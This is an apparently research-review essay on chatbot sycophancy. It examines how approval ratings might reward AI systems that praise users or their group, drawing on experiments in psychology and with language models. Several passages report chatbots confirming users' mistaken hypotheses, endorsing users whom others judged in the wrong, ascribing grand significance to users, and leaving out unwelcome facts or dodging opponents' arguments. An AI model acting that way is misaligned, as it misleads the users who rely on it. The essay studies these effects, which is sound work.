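The average doesn't show what happens to each person. A user who keeps proposing the same hypothesis gets example after example that fits it, and she treats each as new evidence. She becomes steadily more certain, although her only real evidence is whatever led her to the hypothesis.

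Batista and Griffiths tested this with a puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason published in 1960. Participants see the numbers 2-4-6 and try to guess the rule behind them. A natural guess is that each number is two more than the last, but in this version the rule was only that all three numbers are even. The 557 participants spent three rounds with OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Chat. In each round they saw a sequence, stated their guess and rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100.

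When the chatbot showed random sequences of even numbers, 29.5% of participants found the rule, compared with 5.9% for the default chatbot, which had no special instructions about which sequences to show. Confidence rose by an average of 5.4 points with the default chatbot and fell by 56.8 points with the random sequences. Results with the default chatbot were similar to those with a chatbot told to confirm each participant's guess, where 8.4% found the rule and confidence rose by 9.5 points. Someone who guesses "add two" and then sees 8-10-12 will feel encouraged, and won't find out that 2-8-14 also fits.

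Other comparisons in the experiment are less decisive. When the chatbot showed sequences that contradicted the participant's guess, 14.1% of participants found the rule, which is not significantly more than the 8.4% who found it with confirming sequences. In the random-sequence group, 16.1% dropped out before giving a final confidence rating, compared with 1.8% in the confirming group, though the gap in confidence seems too large for dropouts to explain.

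Another group used a chatbot that was told to validate them enthusiastically and make them feel intelligent, but was not told which sequences to show. In that group 11.8% found the rule, about twice the share with the default chatbot. The paper doesn't report a test of this difference, but the result still suggests that the choice of examples, rather than a flattering tone, kept people from the answer.

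Neither model gives the user a motive to protect anything. Chandra and colleagues' user wants only to know the fact, and Batista and Griffiths derive their result without assuming the user is biased. The participants in the experiment were misled about a rule about even numbers, even though no friendships depended on it. But they had no strong opinion about the rule to begin with, and the results don't include ratings of the chatbot, so the experiment doesn't show that they would have rewarded it for agreeing. Batista and Griffiths say they don't know whether the mechanism works the same way for deeply held political beliefs.

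### Praise that carries no claim

Both models represent sycophancy as choosing what evidence to present, but real chatbots also praise users. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) reports that 37.5% of the chatbot messages in its participants' logs ascribed grand significance to the user. The models include such praise only where it serves as evidence.

The two views make different predictions when the chatbot praises environmentalists but makes no claim about waste, as in the third reply the campaigner could receive. If a good chatbot and a useless one are equally likely to say this, the likelihood ratio is 1, and a purely Bayesian campaigner should keep her trust in the chatbot at 50% and her belief in H at 80%. If she is rewarding sources that side with her group, the praise should still raise her rating of the chatbot.

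A defender of the Bayesian view can answer that praise is evidence about whose side the source is on. A neighbour fighting the same waste site has less reason to mislead her than the company's spokesman does, and praise for campaigners helps her tell which of them she is talking to. If she expects 60% of good sources and 40% of useless ones to praise campaigners, one compliment raises her trust in the source from 50% to 60%, about as much as agreement on H did.

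This is a good reply, because people do have to work out who shares their interests, and it would be foolish to ignore friendly or hostile remarks. It also can't be refuted only by watching how people respond. *Directional motives and different priors are observationally equivalent* argues that for anyone whose motives distort their beliefs, there is a fully Bayesian reasoner who would hold the same beliefs whatever the evidence. If the campaigner trusts a chatbot more after it praises environmentalists, some set of prior assumptions will make that rational, but the existence of such assumptions doesn't show that her motives had no influence.

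Researchers can learn more by controlling what users could infer from the praise. A compliment is a sign of shared interests only if the source wouldn't give the same compliment to the user's opponents. If a chatbot praises campaigners to campaigners and oil towns to their residents, users can't tell from the praise whose side it is on. Researchers could therefore tell participants that a program compliments whatever group the user belongs to, then check that they have understood by asking what a user from the other side would see. The praise should then stop working if the Bayesian account is right, but keep at least some of its effect if people simply like to see their group praised.

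People may find it hard to disregard a friendly remark even after learning that it is automatic, so the experiment would need a comparison in which some participants receive a personal compliment instead of praise for their group, with the same warning. All participants should rate the reply and separately estimate how often the chatbot is right. If praise for the group raised the ratings more than the personal compliment did but left the estimates of accuracy unchanged, source trust could not explain the higher ratings, and the Bayesian account would need some other reason for them.

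## The view that affirming identity helps people hear unwelcome facts

Doctors often say something kind before giving bad news, and most patients would consider that tactful. A chatbot might likewise praise the campaigner before explaining the geologists' report. If the praise makes her more willing to consider the report, she ends up better informed, and her high rating rewards a reply that helped her.

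### Why praise might help

The psychologist Steele proposed self-affirmation theory in 1988. According to a summary by Sherman, Gibbs and Binning, who support the theory, people want to see themselves as adequate overall, and can tolerate a specific threat once that view is secure. Suppose the campaigner is also a nurse. She takes pride in having been right about nuclear waste, so the report threatens her self-respect. If she has just been thinking about how well she looks after her patients, she can more easily accept that she was wrong about waste.

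Because she has less to defend, she may weigh the report as an impartial reader would and raise her estimate from 20% to about 43%. Her belief changes only when she reads the report, because thinking about her patients gives her no evidence about waste.

*Bridging the Partisan Divide* (Cohen, Sherman and colleagues, 2007) describes two risks of being open to unwelcome evidence. It threatens a person's self-image, and people who share their identity may reject them. Remembering that she is a good nurse helps a campaigner with her self-image but won't stop other campaigners from rejecting her, which is the risk that Kahan's theory emphasises. In a private chat, though, her self-image is probably the main thing at stake.

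Kahan advises keeping facts clear of social meanings that threaten a group, which suggests a slightly different remedy. When the chatbot reports the panel's finding, it could signal that environmentalists can safely accept it, for example by adding that she can believe it and still campaign for strict inspections. This would make the message less threatening, rather than helping her bear the threat as self-affirmation does.

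### Small experiments with large effects

Cohen and colleagues began with a pilot study of self-described patriots and people who rejected patriotism. Half the participants wrote about a personal value they had lived up to, and half about one they had failed to live up to. All then read a report arguing that American foreign policy had helped create the conditions for the attacks of September 11. The researchers also varied which identity was on people's minds. Some participants met an experimenter wearing a small American flag pin, while others met one in a white lab coat and heard that the study concerned rational judgement.

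In three of the four groups, patriots were less open to the report than the others were. There was no such difference in the fourth group, where people had both seen the flag and written about living up to a value.

The next study recruited 43 patriotic students and replaced the pin and the coat with questionnaires about either standing up for one's beliefs or being rational. The researchers then measured openness to the report on a scale from 1 to 9. Among students given the beliefs questionnaire, those who affirmed a value averaged 6.40 and those who wrote about a failure averaged 5.22. Among students given the rationality questionnaire, the averages were 5.70 and 5.96, which did not differ significantly. The affirmed students in the beliefs group also rated the issue as more important than the other students did, so their greater openness did not come from caring less about it.

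In another study, 35 pro-choice students negotiated over a bill to restrict abortion with an opponent who was secretly working for the researchers. Among students who first wrote down what they truly believed, those who had affirmed a value made 7.43 concessions on average, compared with 3.94 for those who had written about a failure. Among students who did not first write down their beliefs, affirmation made no significant difference.

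In the last study, 39 students imagined a negotiation, and the effect of affirmation depended on the instructions. Affirmed students accepted more restrictions than unaffirmed students when the instructions praised people who stand up for their beliefs (10.23 against 8.05, only a marginally significant difference). When the instructions praised compromise, they accepted fewer (7.91 against 11.11). Cohen and colleagues conclude that affirmation weakens the influence of whichever identity is on a person's mind. If the campaigner comes to the chatbot proud of being open-minded, a compliment might therefore make her less receptive.

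These experiments are a weak basis for designing a chatbot. They had only about ten people per group, and the comparison group had always just described a personal failure. Some of the gap could come from those people taking criticism badly after being reminded of their faults. Without a neutral group, the experiments can't show whether praise followed by the report works better than the report alone, which a developer would want to know.

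The affirmed participants also wrote the affirmation themselves, in an essay that took 10 to 15 minutes in the study of patriotic students. One line of praise from a chatbot may have much less effect. However, Cohen and colleagues cite earlier research in which positive feedback on a valued skill also made partisans more open to opposing evidence. Such feedback is closer to what a chatbot can offer.

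### Larger tests

Other researchers reported similar successes in politics. Binning, Sherman and colleagues (2010) found that affirmation changed how 110 partisans evaluated candidates in the 2008 American presidential election. In *Going Along Versus Getting It Right*, Binning, Brick and colleagues (2015) proposed that people conform to their group's opinions partly to protect their self-image, even when the evidence suggests the group is misinformed. They tested this in three experiments on approval of President Obama. The main results had p-values of .050, .047 and .043, all very close to the usual cut-off of .05. Three real effects could produce that pattern, but it gives some reason to doubt the results.

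Lyons, Farhart and colleagues (2022) then brought together 11 experiments by eight research teams in *Self-Affirmation and Identity-Driven Political Behavior*. Lyons had asked researchers for their unpublished studies of self-affirmation and politics, whatever the results, and included every one they offered. The experiments had between 130 and 3,799 participants, about 8,300 in all, and covered subjects including climate change, immigration, conspiracy theories and hostility between parties.

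Affirmation had no overall effect. The theory predicts that it mainly helps people who feel threatened, so Lyons and colleagues also estimated how much more it affected those people, such as strong partisans, than everyone else. On outcomes rescaled from 0 to 1, the pooled difference was 0.00, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.011 to 0.006. That rules out an average difference of much more than one point on a 100-point scale.

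The results on climate change are the most relevant to the oil-town resident. In an experiment with 696 people, the estimated difference in climate attitudes was −0.03, with an interval from −0.07 to 0.01. Among 122 people who saw a graph of temperatures, the estimated difference in beliefs about man-made warming was −0.31, with an interval from −0.62 to −0.01. This was the only one of 23 estimates whose interval clearly excluded zero, and about one in twenty would do so by chance.

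The pooled figure mixes very different outcomes. Affirmation that helped would lower most of them but raise a few, so some real effects could cancel out. Lyons and colleagues also point out that they extended earlier studies to new outcomes rather than repeating them exactly. They had no way to check that the exercises had actually affirmed anyone, and they think the theory may need a stronger threat than their experiments supplied. Still, a chatbot would have even less control over what threatens its users. Developers shouldn't count on affirmation if it works only under conditions that eight teams of specialists failed to create.

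Affirmation can also polarize people. Lyons and colleagues cite a 2013 experiment by Van Prooijen, Sparks and Jessop with 90 British students. Affirmation made students with pro-environmental worldviews more constructive about the environment, and students with the opposite worldview less constructive. A compliment that helped one of the two example users hear an unwelcome fact might make the other more resistant to it.

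### Praise for the person and praise for the group

Self-affirmation theory gives even less support to identity affirmation. Cohen and colleagues had students in the patriotism study choose what to write about from values such as creativity, a sense of humour and relations with friends, and none of the essays concerned politics. They recommend affirming people in an area unrelated to the dispute. If a chatbot tells the campaigner that environmentalists watched the nuclear industry when nobody else would, it gives her a sense of worth based on the identity that the report threatens, so she may have more to lose by accepting the report.

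The praise also reminds her that she is an environmentalist. In the experiments by Cohen and colleagues, people who were reminded of their identity were more open only if they had also affirmed something else.

Ehrlich and Gramzow (2015), in *The Politics of Affirmation Theory*, compared group and individual affirmation among political partisans. Affirming the group led them to judge their own side more favourably, but affirming the individual did not. This suggests that developers can't assume praise for the campaigner's group will work like praise for her nursing. The finding is about how people judge groups, though, so it doesn't show that group praise would make her dismiss geologists.

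There is a reasonable case for affirming users' group identity. Villicana and Rivera (2018), in *When one's group is beneficial*, start from the idea that people disparage other groups to protect their own group's reputation. If so, protecting that reputation in another way should reduce their prejudice. Similarly, a campaigner who feels that the chatbot respects environmentalists may have less need to defend them against geologists. Cohen and colleagues cite Kelman's work on reconciliation, which suggests that people in a conflict concede more on minor points when they believe their opponents accept them and their side's story.

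Both ideas could be right if the effect depends on what the chatbot praises. It can praise campaigners' generosity to one another without implying that they were right about waste, but praising their vigilance over waste hints that they were. The evidence so far is discouraging, though. *Why Can't We Be Friends?*, a thesis on affirmation and polarisation, describes group affirmation as less successful than self-affirmation at reducing the threat that people feel from other groups. One explanation it tests is that people's individual qualities matter more to them than their group memberships.

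In the invented approval scores, praise followed by the correction scored 0.2 points less than praise that left out the report, and the correction itself lowered the score by 0.7 points. If praise reduced that loss by more than about 29%, the honest reply would score higher and training would favour it. If praise doesn't soften the correction, training will favour leaving the report out.

### A flattering voice that disagrees

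None of those experiments involved a chatbot. In *The AI's Poker Face*, Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues (2026) had people in Britain talk aloud with OpenAI's GPT-4o for up to 12 minutes about whether feminism has gone too far or not far enough. They told one version of the model to maintain that feminism has not gone far enough, told another to maintain the opposite, and gave a third no position. A control group only recorded their own views. All 616 participants rated their opinion before and after on a scale from 0 (not far enough) to 10 (too far).

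Compared with the control group, people who talked to the "not far enough" version moved 0.96 points towards its position, and those who talked to the "too far" version moved 0.38 points towards its position. The version with no assigned position also moved people 0.37 points towards "not far enough". The researchers hadn't told any of the versions to persuade people.

A second AI model read the transcripts and judged nearly all the conversations sycophantic, meaning that the chatbot reinforced the user's opinion and avoided real challenge. Softening disagreement until it had no force could also count. The model found this pattern in about 87% of conversations with each of the two versions that had a position, and in 98% of the others. Yet the "not far enough" version had its largest effect on people who had disagreed with it at the start, so an accommodating manner evidently doesn't prevent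 a chatbot from changing people's minds.

It is less clear whether the sycophantic manner helps. Sycophancy had no significant association with opinion change (estimate −0.05 points, 95% interval roughly −0.5 to 0.4), but the interval does not rule out an effect as large as that of talking to the "too far" version. The researchers didn't assign sycophancy at random, and they had few conversations without it for comparison. They also studied only one model, since retired, and one topic, on which people disagree about values as well as facts.

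People whose conversations were sycophantic felt more positive and thought the chatbot's views were closer to their own. The link between sycophancy and perceived agreement was stronger when the chatbot had a position to defend. So a user can come away from a pleasant conversation thinking the chatbot shares her views, even though it has been arguing against them.

The two versions that took positions also treated opponents differently. The "not far enough" version addressed the reasons of 95.0% of users who agreed with it and 82.7% of those who disagreed. The "too far" version addressed the reasons of 91.7% and 24.5%, respectively, and it changed the subject and hedged more often. Users still found the two versions about equally persuasive, so a developer who looked only at those ratings would not have learned that the "too far" version avoided most of its opponents' arguments.

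### Telling tact from exploitation

Developers therefore have to check the content of a friendly reply, for example whether it still states the unwelcome fact and whether a user from the opposing group would get the same substance.

Suppose the campaigner asks whether engineers can store nuclear waste safely. The chatbot replies that environmentalists forced the industry to take its waste seriously, and that a panel of geologists has now concluded that deep storage is safe. It explains the panel's reasons and the remaining doubts. When the oil-town resident asks the same question, the chatbot says something kind about oil towns, then gives the same conclusion, reasons and doubts. The replies pass even though the compliments differ.

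Suppose the chatbot tells the campaigner that a panel has studied the matter, that much remains uncertain and that she is right to keep asking. Even if everything in it is true, the reply fails because it leaves out the panel's conclusion. A reply can also state the conclusion but qualify it so heavily that nobody notices it. Developers can detect this by asking readers what probability of safe storage they think the chatbot would give. If campaigners answer 20% and oil-town residents answer 80%, the replies to the two groups differed in substance.

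A chatbot can pass either check and fail the other. If it hides the report from everyone, it treats both users alike but never delivers the fact. If it gives both users the panel's conclusion but gives only the campaigner a long list of doubts, it delivers the fact, but the substance of its answers differs.

Compliments need checking too, because some also make factual claims. An AI system that tells the campaigner "Environmentalists were right to distrust the industry's safety figures" is praising environmentalists, but it is also making a claim about safety that the resident would probably not hear.

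The reply can pass even if the campaigner doesn't change her mind, since she may have good reasons to doubt the panel. Passing also doesn't show that the praise was useful, because the praise may have earned a higher rating without making her any more willing to listen. A developer who worries about this could drop the praise for environmentalists and keep the rest of the reply. Based on the evidence from Lyons and colleagues, the campaigner would probably learn about as much.

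## Do people protect group beliefs or rely on what they already believed?

When the campaigner doubts a geologist who says waste storage is safe, she may be siding with other campaigners, or she may just find his claim unlikely. The earlier studies of risk perception and trust in experts don't show which explanation is right, because most participants already believed what their group believed. Asking people to read a table of numbers is a better test. They can correctly report what a study found and still think the study is wrong, so neither loyalty nor prior belief should affect their answers.

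### The same numbers about rashes and guns

Kahan and colleagues ran the best-known experiment of this kind, on what they call motivated numeracy. (Numeracy is skill with numbers, together with the habit of using it.) They gave 1,111 American adults the results of an invented study and asked what it showed. Some people read about a new cream for skin rashes. Others read about cities that had banned people from carrying concealed handguns and cities that had not. One of the handgun versions looked like this, with the figures that Yu and Opfer (2024), in *Cognitive support for political partisans’ understanding of policy data*, give:

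| | Crime rose | Crime fell |
|---|---|---|
| Cities with a ban | 223 | 75 |
| Cities without a ban | 107 | 21 |

Cities with a ban did better than cities without one. Crime rose in 75% of the cities with a ban (223 of 298) and in 84% of the cities without one (107 of 128). The reader has to compare shares because the study covered more than twice as many cities with a ban. Two easier comparisons of the raw counts make bans seem to worsen crime. Among cities with a ban, crime rose in 223 and fell in only 75, and the 223 is also more than twice the 107 cities without a ban where crime rose.

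In a second handgun version, the researchers swapped the column headings, so the same four numbers showed that cities with a ban did worse. The two skin-cream versions used the same numbers under headings for rashes that got better or worse. Everyone therefore faced the same arithmetic, and anyone who relied on an easy comparison got the wrong answer.

59% of participants chose the wrong answer, which is worse than guessing. More numerate people did better on the skin cream question whatever their politics, and 75% of those in the top tenth for numeracy got it right. Only 57% of the top tenth got the handgun question right, because skill with numbers helped people mainly when the correct answer suited their political side.

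Kahan and colleagues then compared people for whom the correct answer was welcome with people for whom it was unwelcome. The first group was more likely to get it right, by 25 percentage points among participants with low numeracy and by 45 points among those with high numeracy. The difference between these gaps is 20 points, with a margin of error of 16, so even in the original data it could have been as small as 4.

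Their explanation is that people stop thinking once they reach an answer they like. A conservative who glances at the table above gets the impression that bans increase crime, which suits him, so he stops there. A liberal gets the same impression, dislikes it and looks again. Looking again helps only if she can work out the shares, so the two sides disagree most among people who are good with numbers.

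But she might also look again because she was surprised. Suppose the campaigner's quick readings of tables are right 80% of the time, and before she looks at a study of waste storage she is 80% sure that it found leaks. If she reads its table as showing leaks, the chance that she has read it correctly is 0.64 / 0.68, or about 94%. If she reads it as showing none, the chance is only 50%. It would be sensible for her to check the second reading but not the first, even if she felt no loyalty to other campaigners.

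### Which parts held up

Other researchers soon had trouble reproducing the result. A guest post on Kahan's blog (Cultural Cognition Project, 2017) discussed an early failure by Ballarini and Sloman and whether their study was a convincing replication. The original researchers suggested that such failures might come from small samples of people who were easy to recruit.

Persson and colleagues (2021) answered part of that objection with a 3,000-person replication that they preregistered, recording their hypotheses and planned analysis in advance. According to Yu and Opfer, the replication did not find that numeracy generally increased the influence of political ideology on people's answers.

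Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023), in *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning*, class the results of Persson and colleagues as mixed rather than as a failure to replicate. They count one independent team, in Australia, that reproduced the original finding, six other studies that failed to, and three with mixed results. They then ran their own preregistered test with 2,355 Americans from a nationally representative panel, after checking with one of the original researchers that the panel would meet the objection about samples. They used the original numbers but labelled them as evidence on gun control, health care, illegal immigration, police accountability or taxes.

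Part of the original result replicated. Participants were 9.3 percentage points more likely to read the table correctly when the answer suited their political side (95% interval about 5 to 14). More numerate people also did better overall, but the gap between welcome and unwelcome answers was no wider among them. On gun control, the gap was wider among people with below-average numeracy (about 19 points) than among the rest (2 points), though this difference was not statistically significant.

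If this is right, a developer that hires raters who are good with numbers will get more accurate ratings, but those raters may favour their own side as much as other raters do. The original result implied that they would favour it more.

Connor, Sullivan and colleagues (2019), in *Motivated Numeracy and Active Reasoning*, tested 746 Western Europeans on immigration. They report reproducing the motivated numeracy effect, but without greater polarisation among highly numerate people. Stagnaro and colleagues count the same study as a failed replication. These accounts conflict less than they seem to, because researchers use "motivated numeracy" both for the claim that people apply their skills less to unwelcome evidence and for the stronger claim that skilled people therefore disagree more. The later version, *Motivated Numeracy and Active Reasoning in a Western European Sample*, notes that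 the sample was considerably smaller than planned, so the study may have missed a modest difference.

*Motivated reasoning about climate change* reports a similar test on the topic in the oil-town resident example. People again favoured results that fitted their attitudes. More numerate participants were better at telling two invented studies apart, but the evidence was inconclusive on whether numeracy changed how much people favoured their own side.

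### Separating the group from the belief

The nine-point gap still has two possible causes, because a finding that bans reduce crime is both good news for the liberal side and what most liberals already expected. Druckman and McGrath raised this difficulty in 2019. *Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning* (Tappin, Pennycook and Rand, 2020) explains how it undermines two of the field's standard designs.

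In the first design, researchers describe identical methods but switch the conclusion, as Kahan and colleagues did when they swapped the column headings. In the second, they give everyone identical information but vary which side endorses it. Random assignment normally lets a researcher say that the thing she varied caused the difference in people's answers, but switching the conclusion changes two things at once. If half the campaigners read that storage is safe and half read that it is dangerous, those who read that it is safe have more reason both to feel disloyal and to be surprised.

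Researchers can tell these two explanations apart by measuring prior belief and checking whether political identity still matters among people who believe the same thing. When Stagnaro and colleagues did this, the advantage for answers that suited a person's political side fell only from 9.3 to 8.1 points. Answers that matched the person's prior belief had a separate advantage of 6.1 points. This result is probably the best evidence from the table experiments that identity has an effect of its own.

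This evidence isn't conclusive, because survey answers measure beliefs only roughly. Two people may both say that gun bans reduce crime even though one is 60% sure and the other 95% sure. If the surer person is also the more committed liberal, her politics will help predict how she reads the table, even if only her belief affects her reading.

Yu and Opfer came to a different conclusion after giving the task to 1,000 Americans. They found no significant evidence that numeracy increased the effect of political identity, though their data were too weak to provide much evidence against it either. When they grouped participants by the opinions they had stated beforehand about gun control or the skin cream, numeracy had the kind of effect Kahan and colleagues had described, since numerate people did especially well when the correct answer matched their own opinion. This happened even with the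 skin cream, on which political groups have no position. Political outlook was only weakly related to opinions about gun control in this sample (a correlation of 0.24), so Yu and Opfer suggest that political identity had been a poor stand-in for belief.

This favours the Bayesian view, but the analysis was unplanned and one of its results is odd. On the skin-cream question, people were right 37% of the time when the table supported their opinion and 61% of the time when it contradicted them. Someone defending an existing opinion should do better when the table supports it. People with no interest in dermatology are also unlikely to have had a firm opinion about an invented cream.

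Thaler avoided having to measure how strongly people believe something by testing claims that each person considers exactly 50% likely, so prior belief should not affect trust. Suppose a researcher asks the campaigner how many of 1,000 waste containers will leak within a century, and she gives 300 as the figure she thinks is equally likely to be too high or too low. A source that may or may not be truthful then tells her that the real figure is higher. If she trusts this message more than she would trust a message that the figure is lower, something other than her prior belief must be responsible.

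Thaler found this kind of politically motivated trust on subjects including climate change, crime, immigration and gun laws, but the study's design doesn't identify the motive. The campaigner might trust the bad news because doubting it feels disloyal, or because she wants to have been right.

### Following the party

Cohen's *Party over Policy* (2003) is the best-known study of party endorsements. Cohen showed liberal and conservative students a welfare programme that was either generous or strict. Students who weren't told which party supported it judged it by its contents. Those who were told mostly followed their party, even when it supported a programme they would otherwise have been expected to oppose. They also tended to deny that the party had influenced them.

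So a group's endorsement can outweigh the contents of a policy. But the endorsement is also useful information, so the students may not have been protecting their place in the group. Suppose the campaigner thinks there is a 50% chance that she would approve of a new waste plan if she studied it for a month. If her organisation supports 80% of the plans she would approve of and 20% of the others, its support raises that chance to 80%. She might learn much less from a page of engineering detail. The students' denials count somewhat against this explanation, since someone who deliberately uses her party as a guide has little reason to deny it.

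*Does Partisanship or Arguing Activate Political Motivated Reasoning?* (Little and Nunnari, 2025) presents a way to test the two explanations using real political information. The order in which someone receives information should not affect her conclusion if she reasons by Bayes' rule, but it should if she has a motive, because the motive can affect only what she reads once she has it. If the campaigner already knows that her organisation supports a plan, she may read the objections to it with hostility, but learning of that support afterwards cannot change how she read them.

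In the first of two experiments, Little and Nunnari showed participants real American ballot proposals, an example of who supported or opposed each one, and some reasons for or against it. They varied the party of the supporters and opponents, and whether participants learned it before or after reading the reasons. An endorsement from a participant's own party influenced voting intentions more than twice as much as a reason in favour did, but it had no more influence when it came before the reasons than when it came after. They also paid participants for accurate guesses about how other members of their party would vote, and tested what they remembered. Neither test showed the effect of order that a partisan motive should produce.

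An important limitation is that Little and Nunnari chose proposals with supporters and opponents in both parties, so a participant's friends could have inferred little from her opinion about which side she was on. Kahan and colleagues acknowledge that few facts become symbols of group identity, and that Americans do not divide politically over whether antibiotics work. A null result on such proposals is good evidence that party labels don't distort all political reasoning, but weaker evidence about nuclear waste or climate change. The test could also miss a motive that was already active, since a campaigner knows which side she is on before she reads anything.

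The second experiment included no party information. Researchers randomly assigned participants to argue for or against a proposal. Among those who learned their side only after reading the information, people assigned to argue for the proposal were about 7% more likely to say they would vote for it than people assigned to argue against it. Among those who knew their side from the start, the difference was nearly 12%. Knowing their side in advance evidently affected how people took in the information.

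This could matter for chatbots, because people often ask them for help with an argument. A campaigner preparing for a public debate may read a reply about waste storage less fairly than a campaigner who is just curious, even if both care equally about what other campaigners think.

In the first experiment, people also rated reasons that fitted their own party's position as more persuasive. Little and Nunnari point out that honest inference could explain this. Whatever the explanation, developers who train AI systems on such ratings could make one-sided arguments more common.

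### Answers given for show

A biased answer may also be insincere. A respondent might work out that the cities with a ban did better and still give the opposite answer to show support for her side. Survey researchers call this expressive responding, or cheerleading.

Democrats and Republicans often give different answers to factual questions about politics, such as how the economy performed under a particular president. To test whether people were protecting their group's beliefs, Bullock and colleagues (2015) offered small payments for correct answers, and the gap between the parties shrank. Paying people to admit that they didn't know also reduced the gap.

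A simple calculation shows why a small sum can do this. Let p be the probability that a person gives to her side's answer, c the value in dollars she gets from cheering for her side, and m the prize for being right. She gives her side's answer if

c + pm > (1 − p)m

which is the same as c > (1 − 2p)m. Suppose she thinks there is a 30% chance that her side's answer is right. With no prize, she gives it as long as she enjoys cheering at all. With a prize of $1, she gives it only if cheering is worth more than 40 cents to her. If she thinks her side is more likely right than wrong, no prize will change her answer. A gap that payment removes therefore came from people who already suspected that their side was mistaken, or who had no real opinion.

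Paying people for correct answers has its own problems. Announcing a prize before people see a table may make them read it more carefully, while announcing it afterwards can only change what they report. To win the money, people may also give the answer they think the researchers will mark as correct, even if they don't believe it. According to the Econlib commentary, Kahan considers the unpaid answer the real one.

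The first of two ways to read the result is that many partisan beliefs are shallow. The campaigner may say 20% but privately estimate 50%. The geologists' report would then upset her less than her stated figure suggests, and a chatbot that delivers it would be less likely to lose her approval. This reading counts against the idea that group loyalty shapes even how people perceive evidence.

On the second reading, people in Bullock and colleagues' study gave answers they doubted because they wanted to support their side. Small payments reduced this, but chatbot users aren't paid. A user can therefore give five stars to a response that praises environmentalists while privately thinking that the geologists are probably right.

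Both readings can be true of the same person, who may hold the belief loosely and still enjoy taking her group's side. But a survey answer is a better way to show support for a group than a rating is. Someone who answers a poll may expect newspapers to report what people like her think, whereas a chatbot rating goes into a company's data and newspapers don't report it. Expressive responding therefore makes it plausible that people reward identity affirmation in private, but experiments on ratings are needed to show how much.

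### When an AI system argues back

Arguing with people can change their beliefs, which suggests that they don't simply defend them whatever the evidence. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), Costello, Pennycook and Rand asked 2,190 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and their reasons for believing it. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo then answered those particular reasons with evidence over three rounds of conversation. Belief in the theory fell by about 20% on average, and the change was still there two months later.

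More recent work extends this beyond conspiracy theories. In the 2026 experiment by Frantzi and colleagues, a voice chatbot shifted people's opinions about feminism even though nobody had told it to persuade them.

Both results are a problem for any strong version of identity protection. The conspiracy believers had just set out their case, which should have made them argumentative, yet many became less sure of it. At least some of them had probably rejected the official account because nobody had answered their specific objections, which fits the Bayesian view well. Kahan could reply that many conspiracy theories are not tied to a group, and that a person who gives one up may lose no friends. This is a fair reply for theories about the moon landing, but less so for theories about a rival party.

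Neither experiment, though, rules out that people reward identity affirmation. A reply can change someone's belief and still get a poor rating, as the correction does in the invented example with three replies.

Costello and colleagues also chose what the model would try to do, and the conspiracy believers assigned to argue with it couldn't swap its counterevidence for a kinder reply. In approval training, raters compare replies. A rater might find the geologists' findings convincing if she read them alone, yet choose a reply that only praises campaigners when she sees both.

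One experiment could measure both outcomes. Researchers would give some campaigners a reply with the geologists' evidence and others a reply without it, and add praise for environmentalists to half the replies in each group. They would record each person's belief before and after the reply, and her rating of it. If the evidence changed beliefs equally with and without the praise, but the praise raised ratings, campaigners would be open to argument and would still reward a chatbot for taking their side. The researchers could also let each person choose which chatbot to use for her next question, since a chatbot that can change her mind can't do so if she picks another one.

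## What earns a chatbot approval: agreement, personal praise or siding with the group?

If the campaigner gives five stars to a reply that praises environmentalists, she may just enjoy compliments, in which case praise for her question would have earned five stars too. On this view, personal validation is enough to win approval, and group identity adds little.

The view adds a term for personal praise to the approval formula and predicts that g, the weight on group affirmation, is close to zero once that term is included. Personal praise is also easier to give. A chatbot can compliment anyone on their question, but it has to know a user's group before it can praise that group, and users would presumably dislike praise for the wrong one. So even if people liked both kinds of praise equally, training might lead chatbots to use the personal kind because it works on everyone.

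### Endorsement in personal quarrels

The best evidence for this view comes from Cheng and colleagues, whose full study appeared in *Science* in March 2026. They first measured how often 11 language models endorse what a user has done or plans to do. The test messages included ordinary requests for advice, posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they behaved badly, and statements about harmful acts, such as pasting a former supervisor's signature onto some work.

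On average, the models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. This appears to mean percentage points, since the human rate was zero on the 2,000 Reddit posts, which the researchers had chosen because the forum considered the poster to be in the wrong. The models sided with the poster in 51% of them.

They then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in one of four dilemmas from the forum and read a reply that either endorsed what they had done or shared the forum's disapproval. In the third, they discussed a real quarrel of their own with a chatbot that either endorsed or disapproved of their actions. The table shows the estimated effect of endorsement, compared with disapproval, on scales from 1 to 7.

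| | Imagined dilemma, tone varied (804 people) | Imagined dilemma, source varied (801 people) | Own quarrel (800 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Willingness to return | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |
| Trust in the adviser's ability | +0.47 | +0.68 | +0.43 |
| Trust in the adviser's integrity | +0.61 | +0.68 | +0.45 |
| Belief that one was in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
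| Willingness to make amends | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |

Endorsement raised every measure of approval, even though the quarrels were between individuals and the replies didn't praise anyone's group. So a chatbot can earn approval without affirming a group.

However, endorsement changed people's view of the quarrel even more than it changed their ratings. When participants wrote to the other person, 75% of those who were met with disapproval apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who were endorsed. Personal validation can therefore change beliefs, at least about whether the user behaved well.

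A friendly tone doesn't seem to explain the approval. In the first experiment, half the replies were warm and human-like and the other half were neutral and machine-like. Tone had no significant effect on how people saw the quarrel, how they rated the reply or whether they would return. The one exception was that endorsement apparently raised trust in the chatbot's integrity less when the reply was warm. That estimate only just reached statistical significance, so it may not mean much.

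In the second experiment, Cheng and colleagues showed participants the same replies but told some that a person had written them and others that an AI system had. Those told it was a person rated the replies 0.64 points higher for quality and 1.09 points higher for integrity. The label did not significantly affect whether participants thought they were in the right.

Approval rose here without a change in belief, because of who seemed to be speaking. A chatbot that seemed to be on the campaigner's side might benefit in the same way. But people have good reasons to prefer human advice about a quarrel, for instance because a human adviser has probably been in quarrels too, so the result is only weak evidence that group membership would matter.

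### What people liked about being endorsed

A chatbot that tells a user "You were right to leave without him" is agreeing with the user about the quarrel and also excusing what the user did. These experiments combine agreement with personal validation, so they can't show whether people rewarded one or the other.

In the imagined dilemmas, replies that endorsed the person's behaviour did better than replies that disapproved of it. The forum had condemned the person in each dilemma, and most participants would probably have done the same if they had read about it as outsiders. This suggests that people liked being excused, not that they rewarded replies matching their own opinion. But participants were imagining themselves as the person at fault, and some may have started making excuses before they read the reply, so the endorsements may have matched their opinion after all.

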